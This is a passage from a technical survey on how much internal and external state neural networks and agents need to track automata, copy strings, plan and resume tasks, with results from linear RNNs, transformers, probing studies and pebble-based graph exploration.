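The update multiplies h by −1, which Mamba's factors don't allow. If the factor is 0.5 instead, each "switch" changes h to 0.5h + 1, so h goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. In half precision, it stops changing after about a dozen steps. With a factor of 1, h counts the switches until it runs out of precision. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extends this argument from diagonal matrices to all others. It proves that a linear model with finite precision can solve parity at every length only if some A(x) has an eigenvalue that is negative or not a real number.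 An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it otherwise leaves unchanged.

To fix this, the researchers widened the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], which required no extra computation. They trained models on sequences of up to 40 inputs and tested them on sequences of up to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best Mamba run scored 0 before the change and 1 after it.

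The theorem assumes that the network multiplies exactly, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that rounding can get round it. For example, suppose the state is a pair of whole numbers (p, q), and "switch" changes it to

(0.64p − 0.48q + 2, −0.48p + 0.36q + 3),

with each product rounded to the nearest whole number. The matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 1. But (1, 3) becomes (2, 4), and (2, 4) becomes (1, 3), so the state alternates forever. With exact arithmetic, it would drift steadily in one direction.

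A transformer can solve parity in a single layer by a different method. Attention averages over all past inputs to compute how many were switches, and the layer's feedforward part converts that count to odd or even. This requires more precision as the history grows, and the feedforward part must map every possible count to the right answer.

### Five objects

Swaps are harder than switches because their order matters. Swapping the items in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 gives a different result from doing the same swaps in the opposite order.

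*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that Mamba and its predecessor S4 can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can check whether at least a given number of inputs are 1. Mamba updates its state using diagonal matrices, and multiplying these amounts to multiplying ordinary numbers, which such circuits can do. Earlier work had placed transformers in the same class. Tracking five objects as they are rearranged is among the hardest problems in NC¹, where circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no Mamba model or transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the objects over sequences of every length, even if its precision grows with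 the logarithm of the length.

The number of states does not explain the difficulty. Tracking only one of the five objects takes five states, or 2.3 bits, but is just as hard as tracking all five. Counting to 60 and starting again takes 60 states, yet it is within TC⁰.

Merrill and colleagues tested this with three tasks that have 60 states each: addition modulo 60, a task in TC⁰ where order matters, and combining the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. One-layer recurrent networks learned all three at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew in both tasks where order matters. For the one in TC⁰, the researchers couldn't tell whether these models were unable to express a solution or training had failed to find one.

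### Matrices that can swap

DeltaNet, another linear model, uses matrices of the form

A = I − βkkᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1, and β was originally between 0 and 1. To act on places 1 and 2, k has the entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 there and zeros elsewhere. If those places hold the values 3 and 7, β = 1 replaces both with their average, 5, and the network can no longer tell which was which. With β = 2, the values become 7 and 3, an exact swap. This matrix is a reflection, with an eigenvalue of −1, so the repair for parity also makes swaps possible.

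Grazzi and colleagues found that a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range fully learned the task when each input was a single swap or no change. A five-layer DeltaNet with the original range worked only slightly beyond its training length, and Mamba did poorly with either range, since a diagonal matrix can't exchange two numbers. Rearranging five objects can take up to four swaps, but DeltaNet applies only one reflection per input. When each input could be any rearrangement, no model got whole sequences of 30 right. Splitting each rearrangement into four inputs let a five-layer DeltaNet handle about 50 rearrangements.

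Later designs use richer updates. According to *M²RNN* (2026), Siems and colleagues multiply several reflections at each step, and Terzić and colleagues use sparse matrices. M²RNN returns to nonlinear updates, with a matrix as its state. *Complex KDA* (2026) adds rotations to another relative of DeltaNet. It identifies an obstacle to tracking all rearrangements of five objects in one layer, but proves that three layers can solve the word problem for any finite set of reversible updates.

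### Shortcuts through an automaton

A transformer can track state without processing updates one by one. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a network that reproduces an automaton's states with far fewer layers than there are inputs. For any automaton, the network can combine neighbouring updates into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. A thousand updates take ten rounds of combining, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates.

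Many automata have shortcuts of fixed depth. A 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes shows how to break an automaton down into simple parts. A fixed number of layers is enough if those parts are only counters that wrap round and memories that later inputs can overwrite. Liu and colleagues call automata of this kind solvable. Some shortcuts need very few layers. Suppose a robot in a corridor receives the commands "left" and "right", and stays put when it meets an end wall. Two layers can compute its position in a corridor of any length by finding when the robot was last at a wall.

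Tracking five objects has no shortcut of fixed depth and polynomial width unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. The five-state automaton above therefore has this property. Liu and colleagues say that the smallest such automaton has 60 states, but 60 is the number of different combined updates, not the number of states.

They then trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, including the one for five objects, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy. The limit on fixed-depth networks concerns sequences of arbitrary length, so it doesn't rule out success at length 100.

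These solutions often failed outside the training conditions. On parity, accuracy fell when the test sequences had unusual numbers of switches, as expected if the network had learned the answer separately for each count. Accuracy also fell on longer sequences, while LSTMs remained perfect. When the training data included the correct state at only a few steps, LSTMs still learned to track five objects, but transformers often didn't. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) cites a comparison in which transformers needed much more training data than recurrent models as the number of states and the sequence length grew, and what transformers learned at one length helped little at others.

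### Four levels of difficulty

The hierarchy paper of 2026 uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to sort finite automata into levels by the kinds of update they need. The table shows which levels different networks can express for inputs of every length. Each level includes the ones above it. Gated DeltaNet is a version of DeltaNet that can also fade old information.

| Hardest kind of update | Transformer, fixed precision | Idealised transformer, precision grows with log of length | Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 |
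|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overwrite a value | At most some cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add to a value, wrapping round | No | Yes | At least some cases | Yes |
| Swap two values | No | No, unless TC⁰ = NC¹ | Unknown | Yes |

Parity is on the third level, and the five-object task is on the fourth. The idealised transformer gives equal weight to the inputs that best match its query and ignores the rest. It can express everything on the third level, so it can solve the task that Merrill and colleagues couldn't explain. Trained transformers therefore probably fail at that task because of their training, although ordinary attention only approximates the idealised kind.

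The same paper also trained networks of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet was perfect on the first three levels at all lengths, even with eigenvalues limited to between 0 and 1. It learned swaps at the training lengths with either eigenvalue range. With the wider range, it stayed accurate only up to about ten times those lengths, although in theory a solution for all lengths exists. With the narrower range, it failed on anything longer than the training sequences. Transformers learned the first two levels at the training lengths but didn't generalise fully on either, and they didn't completely learn swaps even at the training lengths.

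Networks trained on ordinary text did worse. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, one a transformer and the other a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, reached only about 90 percent accuracy on overwriting and did no better than chance on swaps at any length. The hybrid's architecture can express the solution to the swap task, so it failed because of what it learned. Four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, handled the first two levels well, but their accuracy on the other two fell to near zero as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (the pieces a language model splits text into).

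### What a fixed state cannot copy

A fixed state has a disadvantage when any part of the past might matter later. Suppose an agent reads a string of L symbols from an alphabet of size D and then has to repeat it. Once the reading ends, its state determines everything it will output. An agent with |S| possible states can therefore reproduce at most |S| of the Dᴸ strings. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, conclude that its error on random strings is at least

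1 − |S|/Dᴸ.

A network whose state is a vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 1,742 random letters from an alphabet of 26. It can correctly repeat fewer than one in 14 billion strings of 1,750 letters, no matter how it computes its updates.

A two-layer transformer can copy much longer strings. At each step, it finds where the last n symbols it wrote occur in the original and outputs the symbol that comes next there. This fails only if the same run of n symbols occurs twice, which has a probability below L²/Dⁿ for a random string of length L drawn from D symbols. For 1,000 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet and n = 10, the probability is less than one in 100 million. The transformer satisfies the lower bound because its cache grows in proportion to the string's length. Jelassi and colleagues show that this growth is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

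In training, the gap between transformers and fixed-state models appeared long before the states were full. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks to copy strings of up to 300 symbols, and transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than the best fixed-state model. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, Mamba and an LSTM failed almost immediately on longer ones, while transformers declined much more slowly. Jelassi and colleagues note that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The bound on state capacity therefore doesn't explain Mamba's failures at short lengths.

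The right architecture for an agent depends on its goal. An agent that may later have to repeat any message it has received needs a state that grows with the history. An agent that has to follow objects through thousands of swaps needs only a few bits of state, but its update rule must be able to apply each swap.

### Writing out the steps

A transformer can overcome the limit of fixed depth by writing intermediate results into its own context. To track the order of five items through a series of swaps, for example, it can write the new order after each swap, such as "3 1 2 5 4". The next pass through the network then only has to apply one swap to the latest order, which takes a fixed number of layers. This makes the transformer work like a recurrent network. It needs as many passes as there are swaps, so it loses the speed of a shortcut that handles many swaps in one pass.

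Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write such steps and biased their attention towards recent inputs. On parity, these transformers, like the LSTMs, remained perfectly accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual numbers of switches.

Long calculations remain vulnerable to small errors. If a model writes each step correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the probability that it gets all 10,000 steps right is about 0.00005. A wrong value persists through later additions and swaps, but overwriting removes it. This could help explain why the commercial models, which can reason in steps, did well on overwriting but not on the two harder levels, though the tests don't establish the cause.

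### Depth without memory

Fixed depth can also limit an agent that sees the full state and needs no memory. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) study how large a network must be to choose the next action from the current state and the goal. Their analysis covers transformers and other networks that apply the same weights to any number of objects. A network's breadth is the largest number of objects it processes jointly, and its depth is its number of layers.

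The planner works backwards from the goal. If block A is on block B, a robot that wants to clear B must first clear A, then free its hand while keeping A clear, and then lift A. The width of a problem is the largest number of earlier conditions that the planner has to protect in this way, which is 1 here. If a problem has width k, relations among at most r objects, and a shortest plan of T steps, a network of breadth (k + 1)r and depth proportional to T is enough to solve it. The depth can be much smaller if a simple rule identifies the right subgoal without a search.

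The table gives their results for six standard planning problems, each with a single condition as its goal.

| Problem | Width | Does constant breadth suffice? | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World (stacking blocks) | 1 | Yes | Grows with the number of objects |
| Logistics (deliveries) | 0 | Yes | Grows |
| Gripper (carrying objects) | 0 | Yes | Constant |
| Rover (exploration) | 0 | Yes | Grows |
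| Elevator (moving passengers) | 0 | Yes | Grows |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Not constant | No | Grows |

Mao and colleagues obtain these sizes by constructing networks, so the sizes are upper bounds and smaller networks might suffice. Their experiments fit the predictions. They trained networks on a simplified Logistics problem, using maps with fewer than 10 cities. A three-layer network succeeded every time on maps with 10 cities but only 23 percent of the time on maps with 50. A network whose depth grew with the number of cities always succeeded.

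In Blocks World, a three-layer network and a network whose depth grew with the number of blocks both always cleared the chosen block, because moving uncovered blocks to the table at random eventually works. With 50 blocks, the three-layer network took 15.7 moves on average, while the other took 3.5.

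## What trained agents have been found to store

Training doesn't reliably give a network the amount of internal state its task requires. Researchers have found networks that learned less than the minimum although they had the capacity for far more, and others that distinguished hundreds of states when three would have been enough. Some networks also store maps or plans that a simpler method of reaching the goal would not need.

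### Steering a hidden automaton

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents to steer an automaton whose state they couldn't see. At each step, the agent has a 50 percent chance of choosing the next input symbol. Otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain. It earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The symbols so far always determine the current state, but the agent has to work out that state and remember it.

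In the parity version, the agent wins if the finished sequence contains an even number of ones. If the agent controls the last step and knows whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, it can always win. If the environment controls the last step, the agent wins half the time whatever it did before. The best possible success rate is therefore 75 percent. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by this maximum, so random play, which wins half the time, scores 0.67.

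The agents used a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, with a hidden vector of 128 numbers. When Allchin trained such a network directly to output the automaton's state, its output was always correct, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So if the network fails to learn the state from reward, the cause can't be a lack of capacity.

Allchin measured what the agents had learned by fitting a linear probe to read the automaton's state from the network's activity. The table gives the probe gain, which is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. A2C and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, and PPO is the stronger of the two. In the second task, the symbols form a binary number that must end up divisible by 3.

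| Training | Parity: score | Parity: probe gain | Divisible by 3: score | Divisible by 3: probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, five times as long | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

Networks also trained to predict the true state reached probe gains of 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on divisibility by 3, which serve as rough upper limits. By that measure, PPO learned almost all of the state in one task and about half in the other. With longer training, A2C solved divisibility by 3 but did no better on parity, although parity needs fewer states. Larger counters were harder still. When the number had to be divisible by 11, PPO scored 0.46, and its probe gain was 31 percent of the gain from training directly on the state.

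Networks that stored the state better usually scored higher, but not always. When the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe gain was 0.62 and the score only 0.41, so the network held the state but used it badly. The score was also poor on a 20-state automaton that checks the digits of a product barcode, but there the probe gain was only 0.03, so the network held little of the state. The scores alone don't distinguish these two failures. Networks rarely scored high without storing the state. In a larger test on random automata, they failed to learn the state of 106 automata and scored 0.85 or more on only two of those.

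### Why some states are hard to learn

Tracking parity takes two states, and so does tracking the last digit of a binary number, but networks learn to track the last digit much more easily. In the last-digit automaton, a 0 leads to the same state whatever came before, so older symbols stop mattering. The parity automaton is a permutation automaton, meaning that no symbol takes two different states to the same state, so every symbol since the start still matters.

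Allchin suggests that in many such automata the reward carries too little information about early actions. In the parity task, one random symbol after an action makes odd and even equally likely. If the agent's later choices ignore what has happened, an action taken ten steps before the end can affect the result only if the agent controls all ten remaining steps, the chance of which is about one in a thousand. An agent that responds to later symbols doesn't have this limit, but it first has to learn to do so.

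To test the pattern, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five networks on each. In the table, a state counts as learned if, on average, the probe closed at least half the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common state and perfect accuracy.

| Automaton | Number | State not learned | State learned, score below 0.85 | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
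| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Each of these automata needs at most 2.8 bits. A nonlinear probe also failed on 103 of the 106 automata in the "not learned" column, so the networks were not just storing the state in a form that a linear probe misses. Allchin then merged states that call for the same actions and have the same prospects at every stage. No automaton changed category, so the networks were not leaving out only what they didn't need.

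The overall failure rate depends on the mix of automata, and Allchin chose to include many permutation automata, which may be uncommon in practice. Allchin also extracted automata from seven sets of administrative records, including loan applications and hospital billing. None was a permutation automaton, and the networks learned all seven.

What the agent observes can affect whether it learns the state, even if the observations don't change how much it has to remember. In one experiment, the number had to be divisible by 5, and the agent saw an extra symbol at each step. One time in ten the symbol identified the automaton's current state, and otherwise it was random. The agent could already calculate the state from the ordinary symbols, so exact play required as much memory as before. But the score rose from 0.50 to 0.90 and the probe gain from 0.17 to 0.38. Also training the network to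 predict the extra symbol raised them to 0.93 and 0.47. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the starting figures come from three training runs, and five other runs without the extra symbol averaged 0.72 and 0.24.

### Reading a state and changing it

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract a fact from a network's activity, but even a perfect probe can't show that the agent uses the fact. To rule out accidental successes, researchers test the probe on episodes it wasn't trained on and compare it with probes of untrained networks or probes trained on shuffled labels. The ForkWorld experiment didn't properly test on new episodes.

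An intervention can test whether the agent uses the information that a probe finds in its hidden vector. The researcher shifts the vector along the probe's direction so that it encodes state 2 instead of state 1, then checks whether the agent switches to the action that suits state 2. As a control, the researcher shifts the vector by the same amount in a random direction to measure how often any disturbance would cause that switch.

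Allchin did this with seven networks trained directly on the state. The shift produced the predicted action in 32 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent for random shifts. Allchin also tested five networks trained only on reward, whose sequences had to end in 101. In three of them, the shift worked more often than a random one, in up to 47 percent of cases. In the other two it did no better, although a probe could read the state. A failed intervention doesn't prove that a network ignores the state, since the network might keep a second copy elsewhere in its activity.

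A preliminary test on a language model shows that a model can hold information about a task's state and still perform badly. Allchin trained Qwen2.5, a model from 2024 with 3 billion parameters, to steer a number towards divisibility by 7 over eight symbols. Five of six runs came close to the best possible score at some point, but four of those five then fell below random play. In one of the failed models, a linear probe still read the state with 78 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 14 to 20 percent. The probe had reached 87 percent before the model was trained on the task, so it mostly measured what the model could already do.

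### Small automata in game-playing networks

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted an automaton from a trained recurrent network, without defining its states in advance as a probe requires. They trained a small network to compress the hidden vector into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1 and then reconstruct it, and a similar network to compress the observations. They inserted both into the original network, adjusted the result where it played worse, and recorded every combination of values that occurred during play. They counted each distinct compressed hidden vector as one state, then used a standard algorithm to merge states that behaved alike.

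The method works well where the right answer is known. In one test, the network had to recognise strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which takes four states. The method recorded 316 states and merged them into exactly four. With a coarser compression, the extracted automaton was right only 96 percent of the time, and 115 states remained after merging. Small errors in the extraction can therefore make a network's memory look much more complicated than it is.

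Koul and colleagues then applied the method to six Atari games, using networks with 32 recurrent units and several sizes of compression.

| Game | Network's score | Automaton's score | States recorded | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
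| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

These counts follow the Moore convention. The three-state Pong automaton has one state per action, and the latest observation alone determines the next state, so as a Mealy machine it would have no memory. The Bowling automaton ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions, and the Freeway automaton always moves up. The automata for Breakout and Space Invaders score well below the original networks, so their state counts are for weaker players.

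The small counts also depend on the games being deterministic. The Pong automaton with 373 states had 372 possible observations, which makes nearly 139,000 combinations of state and observation. Only a tiny fraction can occur in a game that plays out almost the same way each time. The merging algorithm can fill in the rest arbitrarily, so a three-state automaton can reproduce the recorded games without matching what the network would do in a new situation.

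Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, examined the automata before merging. Wherever the next state depended on the observation, they removed branches one at a time and checked whether the score fell. In seven deterministic Atari games, they could remove every branch without lowering the score, which left a policy that never uses the screen. One Pong automaton chose between loops based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, but the choice did not affect the result.

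Because Pong is deterministic, a player can rely entirely on the screen or entirely on remembering its place in a fixed sequence. The trained networks used some of both, and they kept extra states because training did not penalize them. In Lunar Lander, by contrast, which includes randomness, pruning left 184 of the 195 points where one automaton's next state depended on the observation, and it still lowered the score slightly.

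### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Nobody knows the minimum internal state needed for more realistic tasks, but researchers can still study what information an agent stores. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained LSTM agents to reach a given point inside virtual copies of real houses. The agents were blind. They knew their own position and heading and the goal's coordinates, but could infer where walls were only when a forward step failed to move them as usual.

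In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95 percent of the time, while agents without memory almost never did. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the hidden state from only the most recent observations to find out how far back the memory reached. Performance kept improving until they included about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. A linear classifier applied to the hidden state detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98 percent accuracy. A classifier using only ten of the state's 3,072 numbers was 96 percent accurate.

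The researchers then transplanted one agent's memory into another, so that the second agent started a journey with the final hidden state of an agent that had already finished it. Path efficiency, which is 100 percent for an agent that always succeeds by the shortest route, rose from 63 to 85 percent. The second agent cut out detours, and it did equally well on the reverse journey. As controls, Wijmans and colleagues trained other agents that started with an empty memory or with one that an untrained network had built along the same path. Agents with the transplanted memory scored about 13 points higher than either control, so something other than the memory must explain the remaining nine points or so of the improvement.

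The transplant shows that the hidden state contains information useful for finding shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about how the first agent used that information, because the second agent was separately trained to use it.

Another network predicted a floor plan from the final hidden state. Its overlap with the true plan, measured as the area the two plans share divided by the area they cover together, averaged 32.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent using hidden states from an untrained network. When Wijmans and colleagues tried to recover the agent's past positions, the errors were larger for loops that had led nowhere, so the memory holds less about places that no longer matter for reaching the goal.

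An agent can reach its goal while storing much less. The "Bug" algorithm heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets until it can continue. When given the correct turn, left or right, for each wall in advance, it reached the goal every time, but its path efficiency was only 46 percent. The trained agents were rewarded for quick progress, so they could use information that isn't needed just to reach the goal.

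Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that agents that can see learn an easier solution. The finding fits the theory, since an agent that can see a wall doesn't have to remember it. But failing to decode a map doesn't show that the agent has none.

### Beliefs beyond the next prediction

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues compared a network's activity with the exact belief state at every step. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Their transformers took no actions and only learned to predict the next symbol in sequences from small random processes with hidden states.

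The first process has three hidden states, so a belief is a set of three probabilities, which we can draw as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that can arise form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for that pattern in the 64 numbers of the final residual stream, and found a close match. The pattern emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce the fractal from arbitrary activity.

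A second process tests whether a network stores more than it needs for its next prediction. The process repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where each group of three begins can't use the first bit to predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but needs the first bit to predict the third. The process has 36 possible beliefs, and many of them lead to the same next prediction.

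The network represented these beliefs differently. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between their representations, while differences in the next prediction accounted for only 31 percent. The whole pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers. The network stored what the Myhill–Nerode argument would require, including distinctions that affect only later predictions.

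A recurrent network cannot predict optimally without this, because its hidden state is its only record of the past. A transformer could in principle recompute the first bit from its cache when needed, so the result is less predictable. The pattern also doesn't have to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly, even though the beliefs are not linearly readable. They tested only whether the beliefs are present, not whether the network updates them by anything like Bayes' rule. Their processes had at most five hidden states. In natural language, an exact belief would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress it.

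### Plans on a visible board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can see the whole board, so a large enough policy could work out the right move each time without storing anything. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless found plans inside DRC, a recurrent agent built without a model of the game or a planning procedure.

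Bush and colleagues trained probes for concepts that a planner would use, traced how plans formed in the agent's internal activity, and then altered that activity to check that the plans influenced its behavior. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to play better with extra computation. They conclude that the agent's method strongly resembles a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal in parallel.

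The lower bounds count only what an agent must remember about the past, so they leave out this kind of internal state. When the board is visible, a stored plan contains only facts that the agent could derive again. Storing the plan saves computation, because a network with a fixed number of layers can spread a long calculation over several steps by carrying a partial plan forward.

### Can a probe find a goal?

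Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can find an agent's goals by examining its internals. One reason is that different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, and a single system might implement it in several. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

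That experiment has little bearing on the studies above because they examined activity during a task, not raw weights. Two networks can behave identically but have very different weights, for example because their units are in a different order. Probes of activity avoid this problem because researchers fit a new probe to each network.

The Myhill–Nerode argument holds however a network encodes its state, so researchers can test for the same distinctions in networks that have nothing else in common. Differences in encoding make negative results less reliable, though, because a network may use a code that the probe can't read.

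Rajcic and Søgaard's other argument is harder to answer. They describe a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Its goal depends partly on the yellow things around it being cheese, and nothing inside the mouse records that fact. Probes for task state don't settle such cases, because they measure an agent's progress through a task the researcher has defined. An agent trained for a single task can track its progress at run time while its goal is implicit in its fixed parameters. Rajcic and Søgaard cite similar evidence from real mice. The animals' brain activity tracked their progress through a task, but it need not have represented a particular goal.

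They accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations. For the mouse, the informative test would be to put a yellow sponge and a piece of white cheese in the same maze.

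## State kept outside the network

The lower bounds for finite automata cover only an agent's internal state. In the discussion under the post on finite-state reactive agents, Vardhan explained that the finite-memory theorem applies if the agent's observations don't depend on its past actions, or if the environment doesn't preserve what the agent writes to it. Otherwise the agent and its environment form a larger machine, which may have unlimited memory.

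No finite automaton can, on its own, always report whether it has visited rooms 1 and 2 equally often. Suppose a robot can remotely slide a bead along an endless rail. The bead starts at the centre, and a light is on whenever the bead is there. The robot moves the bead one notch right when it enters room 1 and one notch left when it enters room 2, and it reports "equal" if the light is on. The robot needs only one internal state because the bead's position records the difference between the two visit counts.

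### A robot with chalk

The robot on the ring of six rooms needs six states to avoid stopping too early if it can't see room numbers. Suppose it has a piece of chalk and the walls start clean. It marks each unmarked room and moves on, and stops when it reaches a room that is already marked. It stops when it gets back to its starting room, having inspected every room without storing anything in its own memory. The same rule works on a ring of a million rooms, because the mark in each room records that the robot has been there.

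Marks save less internal state when the robot can't see all the ones it needs. If people carry a robot between ten rooms in any order, it needs 1,024 states without chalk to announce whether it has visited them all. With chalk, it still can't see the marks in other rooms, so it has to count the rooms it has marked, which takes at most 11 states. Writing the count on the wall wouldn't help, because the number in one room goes out of date as soon as the robot marks another.

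The robot also has to know what a mark means. If the meaning never changes, its parameters can encode it. But suppose the robot inspects the ring every night and nobody cleans the walls. It can add marks on odd nights and erase them on even nights, but it then needs one bit of internal state to record whether the night is odd or even. Similarly, the location of a note can be a parameter if it is fixed, but has to be internal state if it varies.

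Finally, the robot has to remember whatever it hasn't written down yet. Suppose it must record which lamps work, and the only whiteboard is in room 1. If it goes round once, it returns with results for five other rooms. These have 32 possible combinations, so it needs five bits to remember them. If it instead writes down one result per lap, seven states are enough, five for the room it is heading for and two for the result it is bringing back, but the job takes five laps.

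Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018), in *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents*, determined how far markers, called pebbles, can replace memory in an unknown network whose junctions all look alike. Without pebbles, an agent needs on the order of log n bits of memory to explore any network of n junctions. With constant memory, it needs on the order of log log n distinguishable pebbles. For a million junctions, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 bits or about four pebbles.

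The method uses the network of junctions as a memory tape. An agent with *a* bits of memory can find its way along a number of junctions that grows exponentially with *a*, so the position of one pebble among them can store a number of bits proportional to *a*. A few pebbles therefore multiply the agent's memory by a constant factor. The agent uses the larger memory to reach more junctions, adds more pebbles, and repeats. Building up log *n* bits takes on the order of log log *n* rounds.

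How much markers help also depends on who places them and what the agent can sense. According to *Label-Guided Graph Exploration with Adjustable Ratio of Labels*, a robot with constant memory can explore any network using three kinds of label, if someone labels the junctions in advance. In *Zero-Memory Graph Exploration with Unknown Inports* (2023), an agent with no memory labels junctions as it goes and can't tell which passage it came in by. It needs more kinds of label as the number of junctions grows.

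*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact in reinforcement learning as an observation that guarantees that a particular different observation came earlier. A folded page, for example, guarantees that the reader once saw it unfolded. The paper proves that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without becoming less informative about the next observation. In a simulated grid, an agent with 16 weights per action and a visible path to the goal earned more reward than one with 64 and no path. These weights are parameters, so the experiment doesn't measure run-time memory. The path also told the agent where to go, because it followed the shortest route.

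### Transcripts, summaries and files

Agents built on language models rely heavily on external state. The model's weights stay fixed, and the surrounding software usually stores a transcript of the work and sends it back to the model at every call. A transformer's cache can be rebuilt from that text, so the transcript preserves the state between calls. People can also read the transcript, which matters for oversight. When it gets too long, the software may cut it, replace it with a summary, or let the model keep notes in files.

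The summary and files then serve as an automaton's state, so the Myhill–Nerode argument still applies, but to everything the model can read rather than the network alone.

*Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses this to count the bits an agent needs to resume a task after an interruption. If its possible histories fall into N equivalence classes, it must still have access to log₂ N bits about the past, counting anything stored in files. In the paper's example, an agent has been investigating a time-zone bug and now only has to name the file to edit and choose one of two date formats. Its six possible histories lead to four different answers, so it needs two bits.

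How much state an agent needs depends on what later steps may require. Suppose each step of a task produces a four-digit number. If the agent only has to report the largest at the end, it needs log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. If each step adds a new input to two of the last 16 results, modulo 10,000, and the agent learns which two only when the step arrives, it needs all 16 results, or about 212.6 bits. Before the last step it needs one bit less, because adding 5,000 to all 16 results would leave the sum of any two unchanged modulo 10,000. Before earlier steps it needs the full amount, because a later step might add an old result to a new one.

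### Removing and restoring results

Mehrotra and colleagues built a test system called LACUNA around tasks of this kind, each with 64 steps. In the main tests, the software clears the model's context at every step and supplies only the most recent results. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on two tasks. In the first, the model alternately stores a number and recalls an earlier one. In the second, it does the sums described above.

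| Results supplied | Store and recall | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 88% | 29% |
| 8 | 77% | 16% |
| 4 | 67% | 9% |

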